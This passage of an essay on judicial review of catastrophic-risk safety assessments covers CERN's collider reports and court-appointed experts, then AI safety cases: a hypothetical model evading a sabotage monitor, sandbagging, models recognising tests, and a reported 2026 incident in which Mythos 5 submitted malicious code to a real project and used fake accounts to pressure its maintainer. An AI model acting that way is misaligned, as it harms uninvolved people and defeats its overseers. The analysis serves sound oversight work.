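The question about credulity and neglect draws on psychology. Scientists who have spent years on a machine may find it painful to believe that it could kill everyone, and may look harder for evidence that it is safe. This kind of bias can affect physics. In one search for free quarks, the calculations matched the expected charges extremely well. The match disappeared when researchers repeated the analysis with a random number added to the data, which they removed only at the end so that nobody could steer the result.

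Johnson was also worried about groupthink. The psychologist Irving Janis developed this idea to explain how President Kennedy's advisers approved the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961. Groupthink tends to arise in close-knit groups that hear few outside opinions and whose leaders already favour one decision. Johnson thought CERN fitted this description, citing the anthropologist Sharon Traweek, who had studied particle physicists and called them "an extremely restricted community".

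Some of the evidence about CERN is weak. In the 2008 talk, Ellis asked the audience to raise their hands if they thought microscopic black holes would be stable, then reminded them that he was holding a laser. Johnson saw this as a message to dissenters, although Ellis was laughing. A judge with only the recording could not tell whether the joke had discouraged anyone.

A physicist with private doubts had reasons to keep quiet. If the collider ran safely, colleagues would laugh at the doubter, and if the doubter got it shut down, they would blame the doubter for ruining the field's best opportunity in a generation. If the collider did cause a catastrophe, the doubter would not live long enough to benefit from having been right. Johnson names no one at CERN who stayed silent for these reasons. The closest example is an article on RHIC by the physicist Francesco Calogero, who thanked several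 colleagues without naming them so as not to associate them with its views. To find out whether anyone at CERN had held back, a court would have to question people under oath and read internal documents.

### How independent CERN's reports were

Johnson's question about bias rests on more solid evidence. The article compares CERN to a drug company that declares a medicine safe because five of its employees say so. Those employees relied on research by one of the five and by a scientist who was due to take up a visiting post at the company.

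The facts behind this comparison are mostly right. The first version of the LSAG report, by Ellis and colleagues, lists all five members under CERN's theory division but gives Igor Tkachev's permanent address as an institute in Moscow. A revised version in September 2008 dropped his CERN affiliation, and Cartlidge counts one outsider on the panel, presumably Tkachev. Steven Giddings worked at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and had no post at CERN when he wrote the black-hole paper with Mangano. But CERN had approved his application for a visiting position in 2006, and he took it up in 2009. Johnson found this on Giddings's own website, so Giddings was not hiding it, though the paper doesn't mention it.

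CERN also tried to control how its staff talked about the risk. Johnson cites a 2007 New Yorker article in which Jos Engelen, CERN's chief scientific officer, said officials had instructions to describe the probability of disaster as zero, not as very small. Engelen argued that quantum mechanics gives almost any event a tiny probability, even a pen falling through a table, and that the public would misunderstand if CERN admitted this. Johnson replies that no critic's argument depended on that sort of chance. The instruction covered public statements and didn't limit what the LSAG could find, but CERN was already giving the public its answer about a year before the group reported.

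Ellis's remark that the safety reviews were "a foregone conclusion" seems more damaging, and Johnson treats it as nearly confirming that CERN had worked towards a fixed result. The full exchange with Cartlidge is more ambiguous. Ellis had said that every new worry about colliders came back to the cosmic-ray argument. Cartlidge asked whether that made the reviews a mere curiosity. Ellis agreed, and said they had no scientific motivation, but added that the community had "the right to expect CERN to demonstrate the validity of the safety arguments". He seems to have meant that physicists already knew the answer and owed the public an explanation. That view is hard to reconcile with the LSAG's report, which needed much more than the simple cosmic-ray argument to deal with slow black holes. A judge would have had good reason to question Ellis about this in person.

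CERN's head of communications, James Gillies, told Cartlidge that the laboratory's safety work had been rigorously reviewed. The member states' representatives on CERN's council had to endorse all its operations, scientists from outside CERN made up the Scientific Policy Committee, and the LSAG study had passed peer review. Giddings and Mangano's paper also appeared in a leading journal, Physical Review D.

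These checks deserve some weight. One of the five scientists who reviewed the LSAG report for the committee was the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, who probably had little need of CERN's favour. But the committee advises CERN on its research programme, so it was not neutral. Journal referees decide whether a paper is good enough to publish, which is a lower standard than most people would want for an argument that the Earth is safe.

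A judge could also notice, without knowing any physics, that the claims of safety grew stronger. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance", the LSAG then found "no conceivable danger", and finally the committee used the word "proof".

### What scientists say in other settings

The later chapter adds a test that relies less on psychology. Johnson suggests comparing what scientists say about the safety of their own experiment with what they say when they have no stake in the matter.

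One example is Stephen Hawking, who called the LHC "absolutely safe" but had written elsewhere that today's theories might one day look ridiculous. This comparison is weak, because a conclusion can still hold after the theory behind it is replaced. Engineers still design bridges with Newton's physics. A better example, from Johnson's earlier article, is the Fermilab physicist Don Lincoln, who wrote on a single page of a book about the LHC that nobody knows how gravity works at very small distances and that the collider posed "precisely zero risk". Evidence from stars might justify great confidence despite that ignorance, but not a claim of precisely zero risk.

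Writing about the financial crisis, the physicist Lisa Randall argued that regulators should consider unlikely events if the harm would be large enough, and that experts can be short-sighted and have conflicts of interest. Yet Randall was willing to trust experts about the LHC, while admitting to not quite knowing how to address the limits of that trust. There may be a good reason to treat the two cases differently, since cosmic-ray collisions have provided evidence about the physics for billions of years and nobody had comparable evidence about new financial products. The test gives a judge grounds to ask for that explanation.

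### Objections to the method

Ellis complained to Cartlidge that Johnson's article read like "the prosecution in a Perry Mason trial", referring to the television courtroom drama, and said that a court's job was to get at the truth. People with an interest in an answer are often right, as CERN's two reports illustrate. Five of the six members of the 2003 panel came from outside CERN, while the 2008 group consisted almost entirely of insiders. A judge who ranked the reports by independence would have preferred the 2003 report, even though the 2008 report's argument was much stronger.

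Johnson can reply that the method measures how far a judge can rely on an assurance, not whether the assurance is true. A witness's interest in the outcome doesn't prove that the witness is wrong, but it gives the judge a reason to look for confirmation. Likewise, people accept that drug companies test their own medicines because a regulator's scientists examine the results. So a conflict of interest at CERN was a better reason for an outside check than for stopping the collider.

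Courts would also struggle to identify groupthink because almost every specialist field looks closed from the outside. Surgeons train together, share a vocabulary and tend to discount what outsiders think, as do judges. If a court treats these traits as evidence of groupthink, it will find groupthink in almost every field, including those with excellent safety records. Scientists could hardly pass such a test, since the court would take confidence as bias and hesitation as an admission of danger.

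The best reply is to insist on evidence from the particular case, such as a warning that managers deleted or a reviewer they replaced. Johnson hoped that courts would find such evidence through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. Because no collider case reached that stage, much of the article's argument about groupthink at CERN relies on general psychology and on Traweek's research, which predates the LHC safety reviews.

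The most serious problem is that Johnson never says how much doubt would justify stopping the collider, so two judges could agree on every fact about CERN and reach opposite decisions. The article's preliminary findings look "unpromising for CERN", but Johnson thought the chance of disaster was slim and took no position on whether a judge should stop the collider.

CERN would have needed to know how to get a preliminary injunction lifted, even though such an order is temporary and judges apply vague standards every day. It could have corrected a specific error or hired different reviewers, but it could not have changed the fact that a theory dated only from 2001 or that the world's particle physicists knew one another.

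### Delay instead of a ban

In *Safeguarding the Far Future*, a doctoral thesis in law, Arvidsson (2023) tries to solve this problem by changing what happens when a reviewer finds doubt. Arvidsson turns Johnson's four questions into "deficiency factors", signs that a risk assessment is not yet as reliable as it should be when human extinction is at stake. An outside reviewer, preferably an international agency rather than a court, would check the assessment for these factors. If the reviewer found reasonable doubt, the project would have to wait while the assessment was improved. Otherwise, it could go ahead.

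A delay can fix some of the defects that led to it, because more people have a chance to look for mistakes as a new theory gets older. RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in its safety review. People can only observe that their own planet has survived, so its survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. After allowing for this, they still found the risk "reassuringly small", so a delay would have improved the safety argument without changing its conclusion.

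Arvidsson gives bias and groupthink a more limited role than Johnson does, arguing that they matter mainly because they make errors in the theory or the work more likely, although a conflict of interest can sometimes cast doubt on an assessment by itself. This is an improvement, because a reviewer who found a conflict would usually go on to look for the error it might have caused.

Arvidsson also considers how the approach would have worked in other cases. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, some physicists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and nobody outside the project reviewed the work that dismissed this fear. Arvidsson thinks a reviewer could have delayed the test. The CUORE experiment, which in 2014 cooled about 400 kilograms of copper to within a hundredth of a degree of absolute zero, might well have passed. The copper was colder than it gets in nature,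 but no theory linked these conditions to a catastrophe.

The mathematician Olle Häggström has asked whether this kind of caution would also forbid sharpening a pencil with a kitchen knife, in case the known laws of physics are badly wrong. Arvidsson answers that nobody has described a credible way for a pencil to destroy the world, whereas the LHC's critics could cite published papers on black holes and strangelets. This answer is sensible, but it brings back something like the German substantiation requirement, because the reviewer needs some understanding of the science to decide which feared mechanisms are credible.

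The length of the delay is a bigger weakness. Arvidsson suggests that a project might reasonably wait for a century, because a hundred years is short compared with humanity's possible future. That would be a ban for everyone working on the project. A shorter delay with specific tasks to complete would be easier to defend. For example, Calogero had proposed that one team of experts assess the risk as objectively as it can while another tries to show that the experiment is dangerous. CERN could probably have arranged that within months.

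### The four questions applied to an AI safety report

A hypothetical AI company, Northgate, wants to release a model that can work unsupervised for days. In an 80-page safety report, Northgate argues that the model cannot sabotage the company's systems unnoticed, because it writes out its reasoning in plain English and a second model monitors what it writes. In 600 tests where Northgate's staff told the model to attempt sabotage, the monitor caught 594 attempts. Northgate considers the other six harmless. Five employees wrote the report with a professor who will join the company in the spring, and they finished it nine days before the planned release.

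| Question | What the documents would show | What they would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Could the theory be wrong? | The monitoring method is two years old, and researchers still dispute it in print | Whether the dispute matters for this model |
| Could the work contain mistakes? | The monitor missed six attempts, and no outside group repeated the tests | Whether the tests were hard enough, and whether the six misses were harmless |
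| Were the authors credulous or neglectful? | The report mentions no disagreement among staff | Whether anyone objected, and what managers did about it |
| Were they biased or under pressure? | The authors' employer, the professor's new job and the release date | Whether any of this changed the conclusion |

A judge could answer most of the question about bias from contracts and dates, but would learn very little about the model from them. The question about credulity is the hardest to answer from a finished report, because the report rarely records the arguments behind it, so the judge would need internal messages and sworn testimony.

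Careful reading would help more with the question about mistakes. If the monitor missed six attempts out of 600, Northgate's own tests contradict its claim that the model cannot sabotage anything unnoticed. A judge could see that without training in machine learning. Johnson's comparison with other settings could also help. If Northgate had warned investors that its models might behave in ways it could not detect, the judge could ask why it made a much stronger claim in its safety report.

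Northgate would probably answer that the six missed attempts did no damage and that its only mistake was wording the claim too strongly. To test that answer, the judge would need help going through the records of those attempts and working out what the model had done.

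## The view that judges should appoint their own expert

Judges usually get help with technical questions from experts hired by the parties. In Northgate's case, the two sides' experts would disagree about whether the six missed attempts were harmless, and the judge would have to choose between them. The third view is that the judge should appoint a specialist who works for neither side.

### Screening the parties' experts

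American judges can already screen the parties' experts. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to keep unreliable scientific testimony out of court. FindLaw's *Assisting the Court* lists what a judge should consider: whether the theory is testable and has been tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method gives wrong answers, and how widely the field accepts it.

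Johnson argues that the *Daubert* factors are useless for the collider. Testing cannot settle the dispute, because only the destruction of the Earth could confirm the critics' theory, and running the collider safely could not confirm CERN's. Peer review favours CERN less than it seems to, because Plaga put his paper online, where other physicists criticised it in detail, and under *Daubert* that kind of scrutiny counts for more than a journal's approval. General acceptance means little when it comes from the people whose experiment is in dispute. It is also circular, since physicists would have halted the collider themselves if they had accepted the critics' theories.

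Johnson even doubts that particle physics would qualify as reliable science in court, partly because nobody builds a second copy of a detector to repeat an experiment. But a judge who excluded all particle physics would have no basis for deciding the case, because the critics' fears came from it too.

The argument about testing is weaker than it looks, because scientists can test many of the premises behind CERN's answer even though nobody can safely test whether the collider will destroy the Earth. Astronomers can measure the ages of white dwarfs, and physicists had compared the furnace model of heavy-ion collisions with RHIC's results. That comparison also gives a rough idea of the model's error rate, which Johnson leaves out. Although nobody copies detectors, the LHC has two large ones, ATLAS and CMS, which separate teams designed differently so that each could check the other.

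Johnson's argument about general acceptance is more convincing, at least when applied to particle physicists. Astronomers who study white dwarfs had much less at stake in the collider, so their agreement about those stars would have been stronger evidence.

Under *Daubert*, a judge could therefore have excluded Wagner's 50% estimate, which had no method behind it. But the test only determines who may testify. Plaga and Mangano might both have passed, and the judge would still have had to choose between them.

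The rule has since become stricter. An amendment to Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, in force since December 2023, explicitly requires whoever offers an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements. The expert's opinion must also reflect a reliable application of the method to the facts. In a dispute over a safety case, this would probably be harder on the critic than on the developer, because the critic can hardly win without an expert.

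Arvidsson discusses a more ambitious proposal, by the legal writer Peterson, to give courts enough scientific skill to become the experts themselves, as far as possible. Arvidsson doubts that this is realistic for a subject like particle physics. A judge who appoints an expert needs to know only whom to ask and what to ask them.

### How an appointment works

Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets out the procedure in American federal courts. The judge orders the parties, at one party's request or unprompted, to explain why the court should not appoint an expert, and may ask them to nominate candidates. The judge can appoint someone the parties agree on or choose someone else, but the expert must consent. The judge then tells the expert what to do, in writing or at a conference.

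The expert must tell the parties about any findings, and they can question the expert under oath before the trial. At the trial, the judge or either party can call the expert as a witness. According to the drafters' notes to Rule 706, every party may cross-examine the expert, including the party that called the expert. In most civil cases the parties pay the expert's fee in shares the judge sets, and they can still call their own experts.

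Judges can also get help from a technical adviser or a special master. A technical adviser explains the science to the judge and normally does not testify, so the parties may have less chance to challenge the advice. A special master takes on part of the court's work, such as reviewing a company's accounts and reporting on them. In Northgate's case, a special master could review the records of the 600 tests.

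In Germany, by contrast, the court normally chooses the expert. The judge sets the questions and directs the expert's work. The expert usually reports in writing, and the parties can ask for the expert to appear for questioning. They can also object to an expert for bias, on the same grounds as for a judge. Administrative courts must investigate the facts themselves and need not wait for the parties to supply evidence.

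The courts in Cologne and Münster could therefore have consulted a physicist about the collider without departing from normal practice. Presumably they did not because they were checking only the government's assessment. But an expert could have helped with that too. The Bundesverfassungsgericht had said that the government must consider every tenable scientific finding, and a judge with no training in physics would struggle to notice if the government had missed one.

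### How often judges appoint experts

American judges rarely use this power. Cecil and Willging (1993) surveyed federal trial judges in *Court-Appointed Experts*, a study for the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. Of the 431 who replied, 86 had appointed an expert under Rule 706, and just over half of those had done it only once. Yet 87% of the judges who answered a second question thought such experts could be helpful in at least some cases.

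Cecil and Willging asked 81 judges why appointments were rare. Fifty regarded an appointment as an extraordinary step that few cases called for, and 39 mentioned respect for the adversarial system, in which each side finds its own evidence and attacks the other's. Fewer mentioned practical problems, such as finding a neutral person (14 judges), paying the expert (14), noticing the need too late (13) or not knowing about the procedure (11).

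One case in the survey was much like the collider lawsuits. Opponents of a new school for children with multiple disabilities said that the site was on an earthquake fault, and well-qualified experts on the two sides contradicted each other. The judge could have ruled that the opponents had not proved their claim, but was reluctant to settle a question of children's safety that way, especially because the other side had blocked tests that might have proved it. After the trial, the judge reopened the case and appointed an expert, who recommended specific tests. The tests ruled out the danger, and the judge refused to stop the construction.

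Judges nearly always agree with the expert they appoint. The outcome conflicted with the expert's advice in only two of 58 cases. This doesn't prove that the experts decided the cases, since 21 judges said other evidence had mattered as much or more. But one judge told Cecil and Willging that "to appoint an expert is to decide the case", and others doubted that any expert was truly neutral. The people who drafted Rule 706 had a similar worry about juries. Carolina Academic Press' *Court-Appointed Experts* quotes their warning that such experts might acquire an undeserved "aura of infallibility".

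Later writers give a similar picture, with few new figures. *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts* (Sidak 2013) reports that Justice Stephen Breyer and Richard Posner both favoured using appointed experts to decide whose testimony to admit, but it still describes the practice as rare. Sidak supported the practice, but he was not a neutral observer, because Posner had recently appointed him as an expert in a patent case. *Court-Appointed Experts Under Fed. R. Evid. 706*, a guide for bankruptcy lawyers, reports growing use of appointed experts in bankruptcy cases.

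### The breast implant panel

The best test of the idea came from lawsuits over silicone breast implants. Women claimed that silicone gel from the implants had caused diseases of the immune system and connective tissue, and by 1999 more than 27,000 cases had gone to one federal judge in Alabama, Sam Pointer, for the stages before trial. Pointer appointed four scientists to review the evidence, and Hooper, Cecil and Willging (2001) studied what happened in *Neutral Science Panels*.

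Pointer had rejected the idea in 1994 because he thought it would be expensive and that new research would soon make the results out of date. Two years later the women's lawyers asked for a national panel, partly because judges in Oregon and New York were already setting up their own. The manufacturers opposed it.

A six-member committee searched for candidates and spent about half its time checking for conflicts of interest. It ruled out anyone who had done research on implants, and looked for respected scientists in neighbouring fields. Pointer appointed the immunologist Betty Diamond, the epidemiologist Barbara Hulka, the toxicologist Nancy Kerkvliet and the rheumatologist Peter Tugwell.

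In his written instructions, he asked the panel how far existing studies gave a reliable basis for concluding that implants caused or worsened classic connective tissue diseases, unusual forms of them, or immune system disorders. He also asked whether other qualified people could disagree with the panel in a way their profession would regard as "legitimate and responsible". A judge in the collider cases would have found that question useful, because an expert answering it has to describe the range of scientific opinion as well as give their own.

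The panel reported in November 1998, after about two years. It found no association between implants and the diseases, and a separate review for the Institute of Medicine came to similar conclusions. The lawyers then questioned the four scientists on video for eight days. The process took more than three years, though most of the panel thought a year would have been enough with firmer deadlines.

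The panel cost about $940,000. The parties spent another $1.16 million on lawyers to represent its members, and editing the videos had cost $165,000 by the end of 2000. The total is less than $100 for each of the 27,000 cases, and less than a two-thousandth of what Strauss said the LHC had cost to build.

The report had more influence than the videos, which were still unfinished in 2001, after most of the cases had settled. According to Hooper and colleagues, claims for these diseases dropped out of settlement talks, and manufacturers paid less. Several courts cited the report when they excluded testimony linking implants to disease. One judge in Washington, D.C. did not let a jury hear the panel's findings. The jury awarded $10 million, but the judge overturned the verdict because it had no reliable scientific basis.

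Some of the problems would matter in a case about a catastrophe. While serving on the panel, one member asked a manufacturer to help pay for a conference on an unrelated subject. The women's lawyers tried to have that member removed. Pointer refused because he thought the work was unbiased and his own instructions had been unclear. He did let the lawyers question the member about the request at length, and he later said he should have put the conflict-of-interest rules in writing.

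The standard of proof was a less visible problem. One of the women's lawyers complained that Pointer had told the scientists to use the standards of their own fields, which demand more certainty than a civil court does. The difference could matter a great deal for a catastrophic risk, because a physicist who reports no good evidence of danger may mean that the chance is one in a trillion, or only that nobody has demonstrated the danger.

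Judge Robert Jones in Oregon used a faster method. He had about 70 implant cases and appointed four technical advisers to help him decide which of the women's experts could testify. They finished in about four months and cost $76,000, including the fee of the scientist who helped find them. Three of the four found little support for the women's experts. The fourth, an epidemiologist, was more favourable, but Jones excluded the epidemiological evidence too, for other reasons. The advisers complained that they had not known exactly what he wanted.

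Jasanoff's *Expert Games in Silicone Gel Breast Implant Litigation* calls the wider use of appointed experts a "formulaic" solution that does not account for how scientific evidence is produced. This is a fair criticism of a panel that only reads existing studies, because such a panel depends on what other people chose to investigate. Pointer had told his panel not to do its own research. The expert in the school case did better by saying which tests were missing.

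### A risk assessment for a Boston laboratory

The implant panel could study women who already had implants. Judges in Boston faced a dispute more like the one over the collider, because they had to review a written assessment of an accident that had not happened. Boston University planned a laboratory in the city's South End for research on Ebola and other extremely dangerous agents, and local residents sued in state and federal courts.

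In *Allen v. Boston Redevelopment Authority* (2007), the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that a state official had been wrong to approve the developer's environmental report. According to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, the report described a worst case in which a pathogen escaped, but did not analyse the likely damage. It also did not consider other locations, although the official had specifically asked for that. The judges could see that these parts were missing without knowing how a virus spreads. A lower court had already sent the matter back, and one of the judges noted that the developer was preparing a supplement on both points.

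The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which was helping fund the laboratory, wrote another risk assessment in response to concerns raised in the federal case. Massachusetts then asked the National Research Council, part of the US national academies, to review NIH's draft. In November 2007 the council's committee concluded that the draft was "not sound and credible", as the Federation of American Scientists reported.

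According to the National Research Council's summary, the committee objected that the pathogens NIH had chosen with the community did not represent a worst case. A better analysis would have included diseases that spread easily from person to person and used a model that responded properly to population density. This gap was important because the assessment was supposed to compare a city site with less crowded ones.

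With a critique like this, a judge could refuse to defer to the draft, since a qualified body outside NIH had found it unsound. When NIH produced a new version, the judge could check whether NIH had answered each criticism. A judge needs no expertise to see whether the new version includes a disease that spreads easily. It is harder to tell whether the model of its spread is any good, but the judge could put that question back to the committee.

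NIH responded much as a court would want. In March 2008 it set up a panel of outside specialists to advise on the risk assessments and asked the same National Research Council committee to comment on the new work. The committee later called a nearly final draft "a substantial improvement" on the earlier documents. In *Allen v. National Institutes of Health* (2013), the federal court considered whether NIH should be allowed to fund the laboratory, and Judge Patti Saris ruled in NIH's favour.

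The committee wasn't a court-appointed expert. The state chose its questions, and the residents had no automatic right to cross-examine its members. By the end, it was also judging a document it had helped improve. Even so, the judges in Boston had access to a detailed outside review of the risk assessment. The nearest equivalent for the LSAG report was the review by CERN's own Scientific Policy Committee.

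### What a judge could have asked about the LSAG report

A court that wanted an independent review of the LSAG report would first have had to find someone to do it. CERN says that half the world's particle physicists come to it for their research, so many of the obvious candidates had a conflict of interest. The committee that chose the implant panel solved a similar problem by looking in neighbouring fields. For the collider, a judge could have appointed an astronomer who studies white dwarfs, a specialist in gravity and a nuclear physicist, none of them with ties to CERN. (Finding neutral experts on AI may be harder.)

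Johnson also counts an expert's fear of death as a stake in the outcome, but that fear does little to bias the expert. Someone who wants to survive has a strong reason to find out whether the danger is real, and the judge has the same reason.

The instructions would have needed to be more precise than "is the collider safe?", because that question would have left the experts to decide the whole case. The table lists six questions a judge could have asked and shows whether the experts could have answered them in 2008.

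| Question for the experts | Answerable in 2008? |
|---|---|
| Which assumptions does the argument about stable, neutral black holes depend on, and which of them has nobody checked against observations? | Yes. Giddings and Mangano set out their assumptions in detail. |
| Are the ages, masses and magnetic fields of the eight white dwarfs right, and how many of the stars could be wrong before the argument fails? | Yes, from published observations. |
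| Would a white dwarf stop a black hole that is too light for Giddings and Mangano's approximation to apply? | No. Nobody could reliably predict how such an object would behave. |
| Does the model that Plaga used really allow a trapped black hole to release the energy of a 12-megaton bomb every second? | Yes. An outside physicist could have repeated the calculation. |
| Does the furnace model match RHIC's measurements, and is it reasonable to extend it to the LHC's energies? | Yes for RHIC. For the LHC, only as a prediction, because it had not yet collided heavy ions. |
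| Could a well-informed physicist reasonably reject the report's conclusion? If so, for what reason, and how likely would a disaster then be? | The first part, yes. There was no accepted way to calculate the probability. |

A judge could not have settled Plaga's dispute with Giddings and Mangano over his figure by reading their papers. An appointed expert in gravity could have worked through the formulas and explained to both sides, under cross-examination, which one applied.

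The last question is adapted from Pointer's instructions. It would also have helped the German courts, because an expert's account of what physicists could reasonably disagree about would have been a better basis for separating reasonable doubt from residual risk than the number of scientists on each side.

The judge would also have had to tell the experts how to express uncertainty. They could have said separately whether they had found a mistake, whether they had found a gap that nobody could yet fill, and whether that gap affected the conclusion. Otherwise they could have answered all three questions with one phrase, such as "no evidence of danger".

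CERN published the LSAG report in June 2008 and started the collider that September, so even a review as quick as the one in Oregon would have finished about a month too late. The judge could have asked the experts to answer the question about Plaga's calculation first, or asked CERN to keep the beams at energies that older colliders had already reached until the experts reported.

The experts would probably have supported CERN on most points and left the question about very light black holes open. A court with power over the collider would then have faced one specific gap, which it could have accepted as residual risk or addressed by ordering precautions like those Plaga had suggested.

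## What an AI developer's safety case contains and how it differs from CERN's reports

An expert reviewing an AI developer's safety case for a judge would mostly be assessing the developer's own tests of a product that it replaces every few months. In the LSAG report, by contrast, CERN's physicists argued from laws of nature and from stars that had survived for about a hundred million years or more.

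The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, took up the idea of a safety case in 2024. *Updates on AISI's work*, a running list of the institute's publications, limits each safety case to one context in which a developer trains or deploys the system. This matters because developers may release one model in several forms. In June 2026 the American company Anthropic released a new model in two forms: Claude Fable 5, which has extra safeguards that block dangerous work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions. An argument that Fable 5 is safe would not automatically cover Mythos 5.

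People who write safety cases distinguish the claim, the evidence, and the argument that connects them. In the example, Northgate claimed that its model could not sabotage the company unnoticed, and its evidence was that a monitor had caught 594 of 600 attempts ordered by staff. Northgate's argument would have to explain why the monitor would also catch sabotage that the model attempted on its own. A judge should look hardest at this argument, since the test results could be accurate and still have little to do with the claim.

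### Three reasons a model might be safe

A developer can argue that its model cannot do the harm. AISI published a template for this kind of argument in November 2024, using offensive hacking as the example. The developer sets the model tasks that a real attack would require, the model fails them, and the developer concludes that the model could not carry out the attack. A judge can follow this argument easily, but it fails once models improve enough to do the tasks. AISI has found that the length of the hacking tasks that models can finish alone is doubling every few months. By April 2026 Anthropic was describing its Claude Mythos Preview as "very capable" at cybersecurity.

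A model can also fail a test of an ability it has. AISI found that models' measured abilities changed when testers let them use more computing power, so a model that fails with little computing power may succeed with more. A model might also do badly on purpose, and AISI has tried ten methods of detecting that.

Once a model is capable of the harm, the developer can argue that safeguards would stop it. These include filters that block dangerous requests, monitors that track what the model does, and sandboxes, which are sealed-off computer environments. The evidence comes from people who attack the safeguards and record how often they get through. In May 2025, AISI published an example safety case for safeguards against misuse.

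This argument also depends on the company keeping its safeguards on. Contractors had 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's models over eleven months while the filters against biological weapons were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed this in August 2026 and downgraded the safety verdict it had given in February. The filters may have been as good as Anthropic's tests suggested, but testing how well a filter works doesn't show whether it is on when people use the model.

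A developer can also argue that the model would not try to do harm. This is a claim about the model's alignment, meaning whether it reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given (UK AISI, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). Researchers test alignment by putting the model in situations where it could misbehave and seeing whether it does. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes methods for testing whether models would sabotage safety research. UK AISI calls testing alignment "a significantly harder scientific problem" than measuring what a model can do. Completing a hacking task shows that a model can hack, but a model that behaves well in a hundred situations might still misbehave in the next.

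### A judge's reading of Anthropic's August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) runs to 186 pages and combines all three kinds of argument. Anthropic published it on 14 August under its own safety rules, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The report covers three dangers: misalignment, AI that automates AI research, and help with making chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic presents the misalignment section most formally, as eight numbered claims.

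A judge would want the conclusion first, and Anthropic changed its wording over the year. In April it rated the alignment risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The system card for Mythos 5, a long technical description published with the model, described the risk as "low" in its summary and "very low" in its body. Anthropic corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June (Anthropic, 2026). It raised its estimate of the risk in the August report, and its *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Mythos 5.1, called the risk "low rather than very low".

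Below the conclusion are the eight claims. The page counts come from the report's table of contents.

| Anthropic's claim | Kind of argument | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" | The model could not do it | 9 pages |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is "low" | The model would not do much harm | 3 pages |
| 3. Unknown, severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" | The model would not try | 12 pages |
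| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts is "low" | The model would rarely try | 2 pages |
| 5. Catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment is "likely to be mitigated" | Safeguards would stop it | 10 pages |
| 6. Catastrophic harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated" | Safeguards might stop it | Under a page |
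| 7. "Threat modeling is sufficient" | Anthropic has not missed an important danger | 2 pages |
| 8. Risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low | Nobody built the fault in on purpose | Under a page |

A judge could learn from this outline alone that the most dangerous case is a severe, unnoticed fault that affects everything a model does. Anthropic is only mildly confident in its safeguards against such a fault, so its argument depends heavily on showing that one is very unlikely to exist.

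Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking so. It says that its experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment each make such a fault unlikely. It also says that its experience with training processes designed to go wrong and the way it trained these models each make the fault somewhat unlikely. Anthropic doesn't claim that any one of these reasons is enough for "very unlikely". Together they might be, but only if they don't share a weakness. Earlier models looked safe partly because they had passed earlier assessments. If models can behave well during tests but not otherwise, that undermines both the track record and the new assessment.

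In the April report, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk". Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, pointed out that this conclusion relied on the assessment being likely to catch a misaligned model. To take invented figures, suppose there is a 10% chance that training has produced a badly misaligned model, and that the assessment never raises a false alarm. A clean result then cuts the chance to about 1% if the assessment catches 90% of such models, but only to about 5% if it catches half of them.

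The report also has a section on limitations, which a judge could treat as a list of questions for an expert. Anthropic names four:

- Models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.
- Their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.
- Models might recognise tests more often than it believes.
- Some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

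The possibility that models recognise tests could weaken most of the other claims, because so much of the evidence comes from tests.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the misalignment section. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as "relatively lightweight" and say they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they checked Anthropic's reasoning but not the experiments behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The risk report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's AI system, which a judge could hardly count as independent.

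When METR and an internal Anthropic team reviewed a pilot report in 2025, they had more access and could see evidence beyond the text. Anthropic reported that both accepted its estimate of the risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence for it. A judge who heard only that the reviewers had agreed would not learn of these doubts. A review may also cover a different version of the text from the published one. METR (2026) reviewed the version it had received of the February report's section on automated research, then wrote a second review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make.

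### The July 2026 incident

The August report covered evidence up to 15 July. On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the institute's research systems. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, some of the models the institute was testing had acted against real people and organisations.

AISI had asked the models to break into a simulated computer network and find a hidden piece of data. To test the limits of their abilities, it gave them access to the real internet and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports a total of 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of those actions involved Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs with unauthorised actions among the 43 in which AISI tested Mythos 5.

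In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and AISI found no real-world harm. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the test.

AISI wanted to know whether this was an honest mistake. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the run in a simulation with no internet access. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers inserted up to 16 pieces of information into this summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model carry on or asked it directly about the maintainer.

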